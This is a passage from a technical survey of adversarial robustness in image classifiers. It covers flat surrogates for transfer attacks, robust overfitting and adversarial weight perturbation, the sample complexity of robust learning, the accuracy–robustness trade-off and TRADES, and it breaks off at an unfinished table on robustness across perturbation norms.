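| Attack | SGD surrogate (%) | SAM surrogate, ρ = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added technique | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| RAP | 26.2 | 56.2 |
| Momentum | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| Random resizing | 47.0 | 72.5 |
| LGV | 53.5 | 54.7 |

RAP adds about eight points to either surrogate, so flatness in the input and flatness in the weights seem to contribute separately, as Gubri and colleagues conclude. But RAP does no better here than momentum, which does not explicitly seek flatness, and much worse than random resizing.

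The LGV attack (*LGV*, 2022) targets many versions of the surrogate, saved as its training continues at a high learning rate. Starting from a SAM-trained network raises the attack's success rate by only 1.2 points. Gubri and colleagues call LGV and SAM complementary, but the small gain suggests that they mostly provide the same benefit.

### Is flatness the cause?

Ge and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no theory connecting flatness with transfer. Zhang and colleagues have since offered a bound. In terms of the loss the attacker wants to raise, it is roughly

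$$\text{target's average loss nearby}\;\ge\;\text{surrogate's loss}-\text{flatness term}-D$$

where D is the largest disagreement between the two models' losses in the neighbourhood. This is a guarantee about the average neighbour of the adversarial example, but the attacker submits the example itself. At that point, the target's loss is at least the surrogate's loss minus D, with no flatness term at all. The bound therefore does not show that flatness helps, unless flat regions are also regions where models disagree less.

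*Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives a different bound and concludes that it challenges the common belief that flatter adversarial examples transfer better. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) is more favourable to flatness, but only when the difference between the surrogate and target models is controlled. Its attack uses a varied set of surrogates and works best when each has its own reverse perturbation rather than all sharing one. SAM similarly generalises better when each small group of examples has its own weight perturbation.

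Measurements of flatness also depend on the scale of the loss, so raw flatness cannot rank different attacks. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that its method flattened the loss around the examples of all five attacks tested and improved transfer. Before the method was applied, one of those attacks, BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, had more variation in loss than simpler attacks because it reaches higher losses overall. BSR still averaged 71.9% on the 12 other models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, more than twice the 33.1% of the momentum attack on which it builds. OPS, which combines random perturbations with many image transformations, had the highest average in that benchmark, 90.4%.

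Flat surrogates could produce more transferable adversarial examples because of how they respond to their inputs. SAM makes a network somewhat more robust to small input changes, and adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget produced an ImageNet surrogate as good as SAM's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes transfer to the combination of how smoothly the surrogate's loss changes with the input and how closely its input gradients match the target's. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) credits Yang and colleagues (2021) with first linking both properties to a lower bound on transfer. A flat minimum may make a good surrogate because it improves these properties. If so, another training method that improved them would work as well.

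## Robust overfitting and perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) combines adversarial training with a SAM-like step, so each update perturbs both the inputs and the weights. Its main benefit is reducing robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on test images late in adversarial training while it keeps improving on the training images.

### The drop after the learning rate falls

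In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on training images kept falling. Test accuracy rarely declines like this in standard training, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

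The same pattern appeared on four datasets. The table shows robust test accuracy under PGD, in per cent, at the best epoch and averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and budget | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
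| ImageNet, ℓ2 76/255 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother but did not prevent the decline, and it reduced the best accuracy. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at both the best and the final epoch, but the gap between the two epochs remained.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the best epoch. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, which seemed a large improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on early stopping, and that the robust accuracy of TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. With the same architecture and attack, PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7%. The researchers concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent algorithms.

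These comparisons use the test set to choose the best epoch, which inflates every method's results, though the bias seems to be small. When Rice and colleagues instead chose the epoch using 1,000 held-out training images, an 18-layer network reached 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% at its best epoch on that set.

No other remedy by itself did better than early stopping. At the end of training, the same network had 44.8% robust accuracy with tuned weight decay, 51.2% with cutout (which masks part of each image) and 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement, to 59.8%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

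### The AWP objective

Early stopping ends training before the network has finished fitting its training data. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, looked for a way to continue training without losing robustness. Their 18-layer network ended with robust accuracy of 84% on CIFAR-10 training images and 43% on test images. To measure how sharply the loss changed around the network's weights, they moved the weights in random directions and recomputed the adversarial examples each time. The loss landscape stayed fairly flat until about the best epoch, the 103rd, and then became steadily sharper. Earlier studies had found no connection between sharpness and robust overfitting, but they had reused the unperturbed network's adversarial examples, which underestimates the loss.

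AWP therefore trains the network to have a low adversarial loss at the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v\in V(\theta)}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),\qquad V(\theta)=\{v:\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l\}$$

Here θ_l denotes the weights of layer l, and v_l denotes their perturbation. Each of the n examples has its own input perturbation δᵢ, but all n examples share v. Wu and colleagues say that the two maximisations are not exchangeable. The order of the maximisations does not affect the value, but v must stay outside the average because otherwise each example would get its own weight perturbation.

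The budget for each layer is a fraction γ of the norm of that layer's weights, usually between 0.1% and 1%. Like ASAM's relative budget, this prevents layer rescaling from distorting the objective the way it distorts SAM's sharpness.

With the default settings, one training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch and run ten-step PGD on the inputs at the current weights θ.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed inputs. Move each layer along its part of this gradient, within its budget, to obtain v.
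3. Compute the gradient again at θ + v, with the same perturbed inputs.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step against the gradient from step 3.

For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and input (1, −0.5), the worst input at ε = 0.5 is (0.5, 0), where the score is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31. The weights have length 2.24, so with γ = 0.1, a much larger value than usual, they can move by up to 0.224. The loss rises fastest when the first weight decreases, so the weight perturbation is v = (−0.224, 0). It lowers the score to 0.89 and raises the loss to 0.34. The gradient for the update is 8% larger than it would be without v.

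In this example, the worst input for the original weights is also the worst for the perturbed ones. This may not be true in a deep network, and the default step does not recompute the inputs after finding v, so it only approximates the joint maximum. The step adds one gradient computation to the eleven that ten-step PGD training already needs. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% extra training time.

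### Gains and ablations

The table compares an 18-layer network trained with and without AWP. Each entry gives the best / final robust test accuracy, in per cent, under 20-step PGD. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2.

| Dataset and norm | PGD training | PGD training with AWP |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36 / 44.49 | 59.12 / 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79 / 44.44 | 55.39 / 54.73 |
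| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22 / 20.82 | 30.71 / 30.28 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87 / 65.03 | 72.57 / 67.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15 / 65.93 | 72.69 / 72.08 |

The two best-epoch figures for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ come from a companion experiment with γ = 0.005, while the other AWP networks used γ = 0.01. In that row, AWP adds 2.6 points at the best epoch and 10.3 at the final one, so roughly three quarters of its final advantage comes from avoiding the late decline. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes AWP's benefit mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. On SVHN under ℓ2, however, the drop from the best epoch to the final one is larger with AWP (4.8 points) than without it (1.8).

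The gain at the best epoch is smaller, but it also appears under AutoAttack. On a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. For RST, which also trains on unlabelled images, the increase was only 0.5 points. Clean accuracy fell by half a point with PGD training and rose by 0.7 points with TRADES.

Searching for v with five or ten steps instead of one barely changed robust accuracy, and alternating repeatedly between inputs and weights added little while requiring much more computation. Extra inner steps had also made little difference in SAM. The size of the weight perturbation mattered more. With γ = 0.02, the loss was flattest and the gap between training and test accuracy smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both sets.

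Random weight perturbations hardly improved test robustness for γ up to 0.3, and they reduced it at 0.6 and above. This weakens the theoretical case for AWP because that case, like SAM's, rests on a PAC-Bayes bound about random noise.

### Measuring the flatness of the robust loss

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots. Stutz and colleagues measured it, as the average rise in the robust loss when the weights move at random:

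$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta+v,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

A lower value means a flatter loss. They averaged the rise in loss over test images and ten random weight perturbations, limiting the perturbation in each layer to half the norm of that layer's weights. They also measured the worst-case rise, with a limit of 0.075% of each layer's norm. Both limits are relative to the size of the weights because rescaling one network's weights had changed its largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the scaling, without affecting its robustness.

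During PGD training on CIFAR-10, the flatness value rose together with the robust test loss as soon as robust overfitting began. Across all the networks Stutz and colleagues trained, robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. AWP explicitly optimises worst-case flatness, although Stutz and colleagues warn that this measure depends more on the chosen limit.

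The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of some of these networks under AutoAttack. SiLU is a smooth activation function, label smoothing makes the correct label slightly less certain, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions.

| Training | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, early-stopped | Average-case flatness, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.3 | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 |
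| PGD with SiLU | 94.4 | 40.0 | 46.3 | 1.71 |
| PGD with label smoothing | 92.0 | 38.8 | 46.0 | 0.65 |
| PGD with Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 |
| PGD with AWP | 56.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 |
| PGD with unlabelled images | 56.8 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 |

The correlation does not show that making the loss flatter makes a network more robust. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest loss in the table but lower test accuracy than AWP, while SiLU gave both a sharper loss and higher accuracy than the baseline. Flatness is also a poor predictor of the best accuracy a method can reach. Stutz and colleagues divided the methods into three groups by final robust accuracy, with average flatness values of 0.40, 0.69 and 1.21. Their early-stopped accuracies were 46.4%, 44.0% and 45.6%, so the sharpest group came second. Final flatness mostly separates methods that overfit late in training from those that do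 not.

The correlation between flatness and robust loss may partly reflect confidence, because both depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose a two-class network gives an adversarial example a margin of −4, for a loss of 4.02, and a weight perturbation lowers the margin to −6. The loss rises by 1.98. If we divide all the scores by ten, the loss is 0.91 and the same relative change raises it by only 0.12. The rescaled network looks flatter and has a lower robust loss, but it gives the same answers. Stutz and colleagues found that when the loss is above ln 10, or about 2.3, reducing it barely reduces the number of errors, and overfitted networks are usually in that range. Flatness still correlates with the number of errors, but less regularly.

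### Memorised examples

A sharp loss could cause robust overfitting or merely accompany it. AWP is the best evidence for a causal role, since it perturbs the weights and reduces the overfitting, but it also makes the training images harder to fit. Other explanations focus on what the network learns when it fits those images.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the training labels. Adversarial training pushes the network towards full confidence in the correct class even for images near a class boundary, where a perturbed image may deserve a less certain label. To test whether a network can memorise adversarial examples, they gave the CIFAR-10 training images completely random labels. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them. PGD training did not converge, because its gradients changed abruptly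 as the weights moved, until they began with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial one. Deep networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise adversarial examples with arbitrary labels.

Stutz and colleagues found that adding label noise raised final robust accuracy from 37.2% to 43.8%, whereas it should make robust overfitting worse if memorising bad labels is the cause. Their result is compatible with that explanation if the noise changes during training, because the network then has no fixed wrong label to memorise. Dong and colleagues report that penalising overconfident predictions removes most robust overfitting. This supports the memorisation explanation, although the penalty also lowers the scale of the scores and so flattens the loss.

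Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, locate the harm in particular images. They call an image hard if networks misclassify it through much of training. When the learning rate fell, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easiest 10,000 barely changed. This suggests that removing hard images should help:

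| Images removed from training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing a fifth of the training set improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing more reduced the benefit, as did using a smaller ε. When Lee and colleagues instead gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust test accuracy hardly changed, so the correct labels of those images had contributed almost nothing to it.

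Networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they trained on them and 0% when they did not. This difference is less informative than it looks, because Lee and colleagues selected these images for being ones that networks get wrong, so a very low score without training on them is to be expected. Their theorem that hard examples reduce robustness also assumes much of its conclusion, because it gives hard examples a feature that is robust in training and fragile at test time.

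*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary and catastrophic overfitting, and traces both, along with robust overfitting, to networks suddenly becoming highly confident about certain training examples.

### An imbalance between attacker and learner

Standard training also memorises hard images and lowers the learning rate, usually without harming test accuracy. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore look for the cause of robust overfitting in the contest between attacker and learner. At a high learning rate, the learner cannot fit all the patterns that the attacker adds to the training images. A lower rate lets the learner draw finer boundaries and memorise those patterns, while the attacker gets no stronger.

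Suppose an attack adds dog-like patterns, invisible to people, to a training image of a cat. A network that memorises the altered image as a cat learns to associate those patterns with cats. An attacker can then make the network mistake a test image of a dog for a cat by strengthening the dog-like patterns already in the image.

If this account is right, a network that often mistook cats for dogs in training before the learning rate fell should more often mistake dogs for cats in testing afterwards. The other accounts do not imply this. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. The correlation grew after the learning rate fell and stayed near zero when they kept the rate constant. The errors in the two directions also became more equal.

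The timing of robust overfitting also fits this explanation. In their runs, it did not occur without a cut in the learning rate, and it began immediately whenever they made the cut. Larger cuts produced larger declines. They also collected adversarial examples that had fooled the network at epoch 60. The network later classified fewer than 25% of these correctly without a cut, but most of them after one.

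These experiments show that the lower learning rate triggers the memorisation, but they support an imbalance less directly, since the same timing would be expected under any account based on memorisation. Varying the attacker's strength is a better test. Robust overfitting grew with the attack budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank, which makes sense if the learner can no longer fit the strongest attacks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found the same rise, with a mild effect at 2/255 and a severe one at 8/255. Wang and colleagues also report that strengthening the attacker after the learning rate cut, or making the cut smaller, reduces the decline.

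The three explanations can all be partly right. A lower learning rate may let the network memorise misleading patterns in hard images, and the complicated boundaries needed to memorise them may make the loss sharp. The wrong-surrogate explanation behind BETA-AT has less support because it does not predict these effects of the learning rate.

### Step size and sharpness in theory

Theorists have studied robust overfitting through the stability of training algorithms and the complexity of what networks learn, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises. Most proofs about how adversarial training progresses assume tiny steps. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) allow any constant step size η, but only for a linear binary classifier. They assume that each training step uses the whole dataset, that the attacker solves the ℓ∞ problem exactly, and that some linear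 classifier classifies every perturbed training example correctly.

Under these assumptions, the weights turn towards the direction with the largest margin on the perturbed data. After t steps, their distance from that direction is at most of order ln(ln t)/ln t, an expression that falls only from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice give a two-example dataset on which training converges no faster than this. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues needed a step size that shrank exponentially with the dimension.

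Large steps can speed up standard training of this model, and its loss eventually falls at every step. Neither is guaranteed in adversarial training. For any budget ε below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps stays above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training never stops, the loss rises infinitely often. The dataset has a single example with one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones. The attacker can reverse the tiny features, so their best weights are zero, but fixed steps keep overshooting zero, and the small errors add up. The construction is extreme, since it needs 1.6 billion features for T = 100. On any fixed dataset that meets the assumptions, the loss still falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

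In experiments on deep networks, Feng and Paudice defined sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue with the adversarial examples held fixed. In a direction of curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so training becomes unstable once h exceeds 2/η. In standard training, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend in all four kinds of network tested, including a ResNet and a vision transformer. Random changes to the inputs did not produce the decline, so training on different images at each step does not by itself explain it.

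They proved a similar contrast for a two-parameter model, assuming that training starts in a particular region, takes small steps and follows a path that meets a technical condition. Standard training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η, while adversarial training ends with a sharpness of order η + ε². With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 200 for standard training and of the order of 0.02 for adversarial training.

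A downward trend in sharpness seems to conflict with the sharpening that Wu and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues saw late in training. But Feng and Paudice used a squared-error loss, the whole dataset for each update and a constant learning rate, whereas robust overfitting usually begins when the learning rate falls. Cutting the rate tenfold raises the stability limit 2/η tenfold, which could then let the weights settle in much sharper minima. Feng and Paudice did not test this, because they tracked sharpness at constant learning rates and did not measure robust test accuracy after a cut.

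## How far robustness extends to new data and new attacks

Methods that limit robust overfitting still leave networks less robust on new images than on their training images. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test data under the same attack and budget. It was 11.2 points for the network that Stutz and colleagues trained with AWP. A deployed network may also be exposed to kinds of perturbation not used in training, and robustness to one kind often does not carry over to another.

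### The size of the gap

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gap on several datasets with a ten-step PGD attack. Restricted ImageNet uses only some of ImageNet's classes. All figures except the budgets are in per cent or percentage points.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap | Clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
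| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | PGD | 43.5 | 49.9 | 16.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | PGD | 82.3 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 97.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network resisted the attack on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. The standard network has no such gap because the attack succeeds on every image in both sets, so a small gap does not by itself mean that a network is robust.

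Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With one setting of TRADES, dropout cut the gap on CIFAR-10 from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. With PGD training, dropout cut the gap by 5.9 points, but robust test accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%, so the gap narrowed only because the network fitted the training images less well.

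### How many examples robust learning needs

A training set large enough for good clean accuracy may be too small for good robust accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a model with two classes, in which each input has d features:

$$x = y\mu+\sigma z,\qquad \|\mu\|_2=\sqrt{d}$$

Here y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ is the mean of class +1, and z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. The learner is not given μ. A simple method is to estimate μ by averaging yx over the training examples, then use the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

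Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of μ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. With one training example, each weight is an entry of μ plus noise five times as large. On a new input, the errors in the weights mostly cancel. The average margin is about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

An attacker does not let the errors cancel. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum much larger. With ε = 0.5, the margin falls by about 20,300, so nearly every input is misclassified. If the weights were exactly μ, the margin would fall by only 5,000 and the attack would fail. Averaging more examples brings the weights closer to μ:

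| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | about 99% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). One example is then enough, with high probability, for a clean error of at most 1%. The number n needed for a low robust error satisfies

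$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. With a hundred times as many features, robust learning therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples, while standard learning still needs one. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm and every type of classifier. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

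The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes small perturbations. Nearly all pixels in MNIST digits are black or white, which helps explain why the robust gap is so small on that dataset. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned a similar threshold by itself.

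The constants in the bound are unknown for real images, so it can't be used to calculate how many training images CIFAR-10 would need. Experiments with smaller training sets are consistent with the bound, however. As Schmidt and colleagues added training images from SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. It mostly studies networks whose scores cannot change faster than their inputs, for which one can compute a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy instead of relying on an attack.

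### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

More data would not help if high accuracy and high robustness were incompatible. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that they can be incompatible. Their proof uses a model of robust and non-robust features that others later applied to SAM. In this model, the robust feature matches the label y with probability p, while the many weak non-robust features, each with mean ηy, together predict the label almost perfectly.

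If p = 0.95, the robust feature points to the wrong class in five of every 100 examples, and only the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only one error per 100 examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four of these five.

An attacker with a budget of 2η can make the weak features look like draws from the opposite class. The robust feature is right in 95 of every 100 examples, and after the attack these inputs show the same disagreement between the two kinds of feature as the five awkward ones. The classifier again predicts the class that the weak features indicate at least four times in five, but that class is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

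A classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ, where δ is an error rate and not a perturbation, has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). Lowering clean accuracy to 96% raises this limit to 76%, and a classifier that uses only the robust feature has clean and robust accuracy of 95%. The limit holds even with unlimited training data.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. In a version with one weak feature, if an input of class +1 has a first feature of −1, the attack leaves both features pointing to class −1. This arguably changes the correct class, which the worst-case formula assumes stays fixed.

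Yang and colleagues replied by measuring the distances between real images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, and any test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.220. An attacker who can change each pixel value by the usual maximum of 0.031 could close only 0.062 of that distance by moving both images towards each other. The researchers found similar results for MNIST, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet after setting aside a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

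Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Suppose examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class with the possible example closest to the input. After a perturbation smaller than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier answers correctly. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

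The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The theorem requires any two possible images from different classes to be far apart, while the measurements cover only the images in the dataset, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Random points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart, even when their distributions overlap.

Data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the separation test. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 and 50,000 examples, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Yet by the theorem, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on these data can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The separation of benchmark images therefore doesn't rule out an inherent conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, although nothing shows that real images behave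 like the model.

In practice, the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets.

### TRADES and the choice of balance

TRADES, which served as a baseline in several of the comparisons above, lets the user choose the balance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the identity

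$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

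Here p(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and D, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such vectors differ. The attacker's term does not contain the label, so it rewards the model for giving the same answer throughout the ball, whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose one two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 at the worst perturbation, while a more cautious model gives 0.7 and 0.6. PGD training cannot distinguish them, because both have a loss of 0.51 at the worst perturbation. TRADES can:

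| Model | Clean loss | Divergence | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 falling to 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 falling to 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

With β = 1 the confident model is better, and with β = 6 the cautious one is.

The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0. Its gradient there is also zero, so PGD would not move.

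Zhang and colleagues varied β for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15, while raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount and raises robust accuracy by only 2.4. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed above 99.1% at every setting, so there was almost no trade-off.

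These figures are for one method trained on 50,000 images, so they are not a limit on what is possible. They were also measured with PGD, which usually gives higher figures than AutoAttack.

### Extra images and generated images

Additional training images can improve both clean and robust accuracy, even without human labels. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones give an accurate and robust classifier. This is plausible because a classifier built from the single labelled example already has low clean error, so it can label the other examples. Averaging these newly labelled examples then removes most of the noise from the weights.

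Robust self-training applies the same idea to images. A network trained in the standard way labels the extra images, and a second network trains adversarially on all the images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version with the TRADES penalty. On the extra images, the penalty compares the second network's prediction for the perturbed image with the standard network's prediction for the clean one. The second network thus learns to match the standard network's predictions under attack, which should limit the loss of clean accuracy.

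In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled photographs and reached 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Later researchers replaced the photographs with images from generative models. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on millions of images from a diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise. Their largest network reached 70.69%.

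The newer network had a clean accuracy of about 93%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87% and an accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack. The newer network was also much larger, so the data did not produce the whole gain. But clean and robust accuracy rose together, so the trade-off between them in the earlier networks was not a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Based Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are curves that relate robust accuracy to network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated images. They found from these curves that earlier researchers had divided their computation inefficiently among these factors. With a better division, they passed the previous record with 20% less training computation, and their best network reached about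 74% robust accuracy.

The same curves predict that robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%, so larger networks and datasets alone would be an impractical way to make large gains. That ceiling is extrapolated well beyond any trained network, but in a small experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people perturbed images that had fooled the best network and estimated that human accuracy under the attack would also level off near 90%. Some of the perturbed images no longer matched their original labels.

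Even if two unperturbed images of different classes are well separated in pixel values, a point close to one of them may be unrecognisable or look like something else. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget therefore seems slightly too large to assume that no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer, so 100% robust accuracy would be the wrong target.

### Perturbations not used in training

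Two budgets in different norms can each allow changes that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change all 3,072 pixel values in an image, but each by at most 0.03. An ℓ1 budget of 12 limits the sum of the absolute changes to 12, so an attacker can change 12 pixel values from 0 to 1 but can't change all 3,072 by 0.03, which would add up to about 92.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tests how well robustness carries over between norms. It compares networks trained against one norm with networks trained against three, using three methods:

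- MAX runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss.
- AVG trains on all three perturbations.
- Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single attack. At every step it tries a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The attacks used 1,000 test images, and the last column counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

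| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
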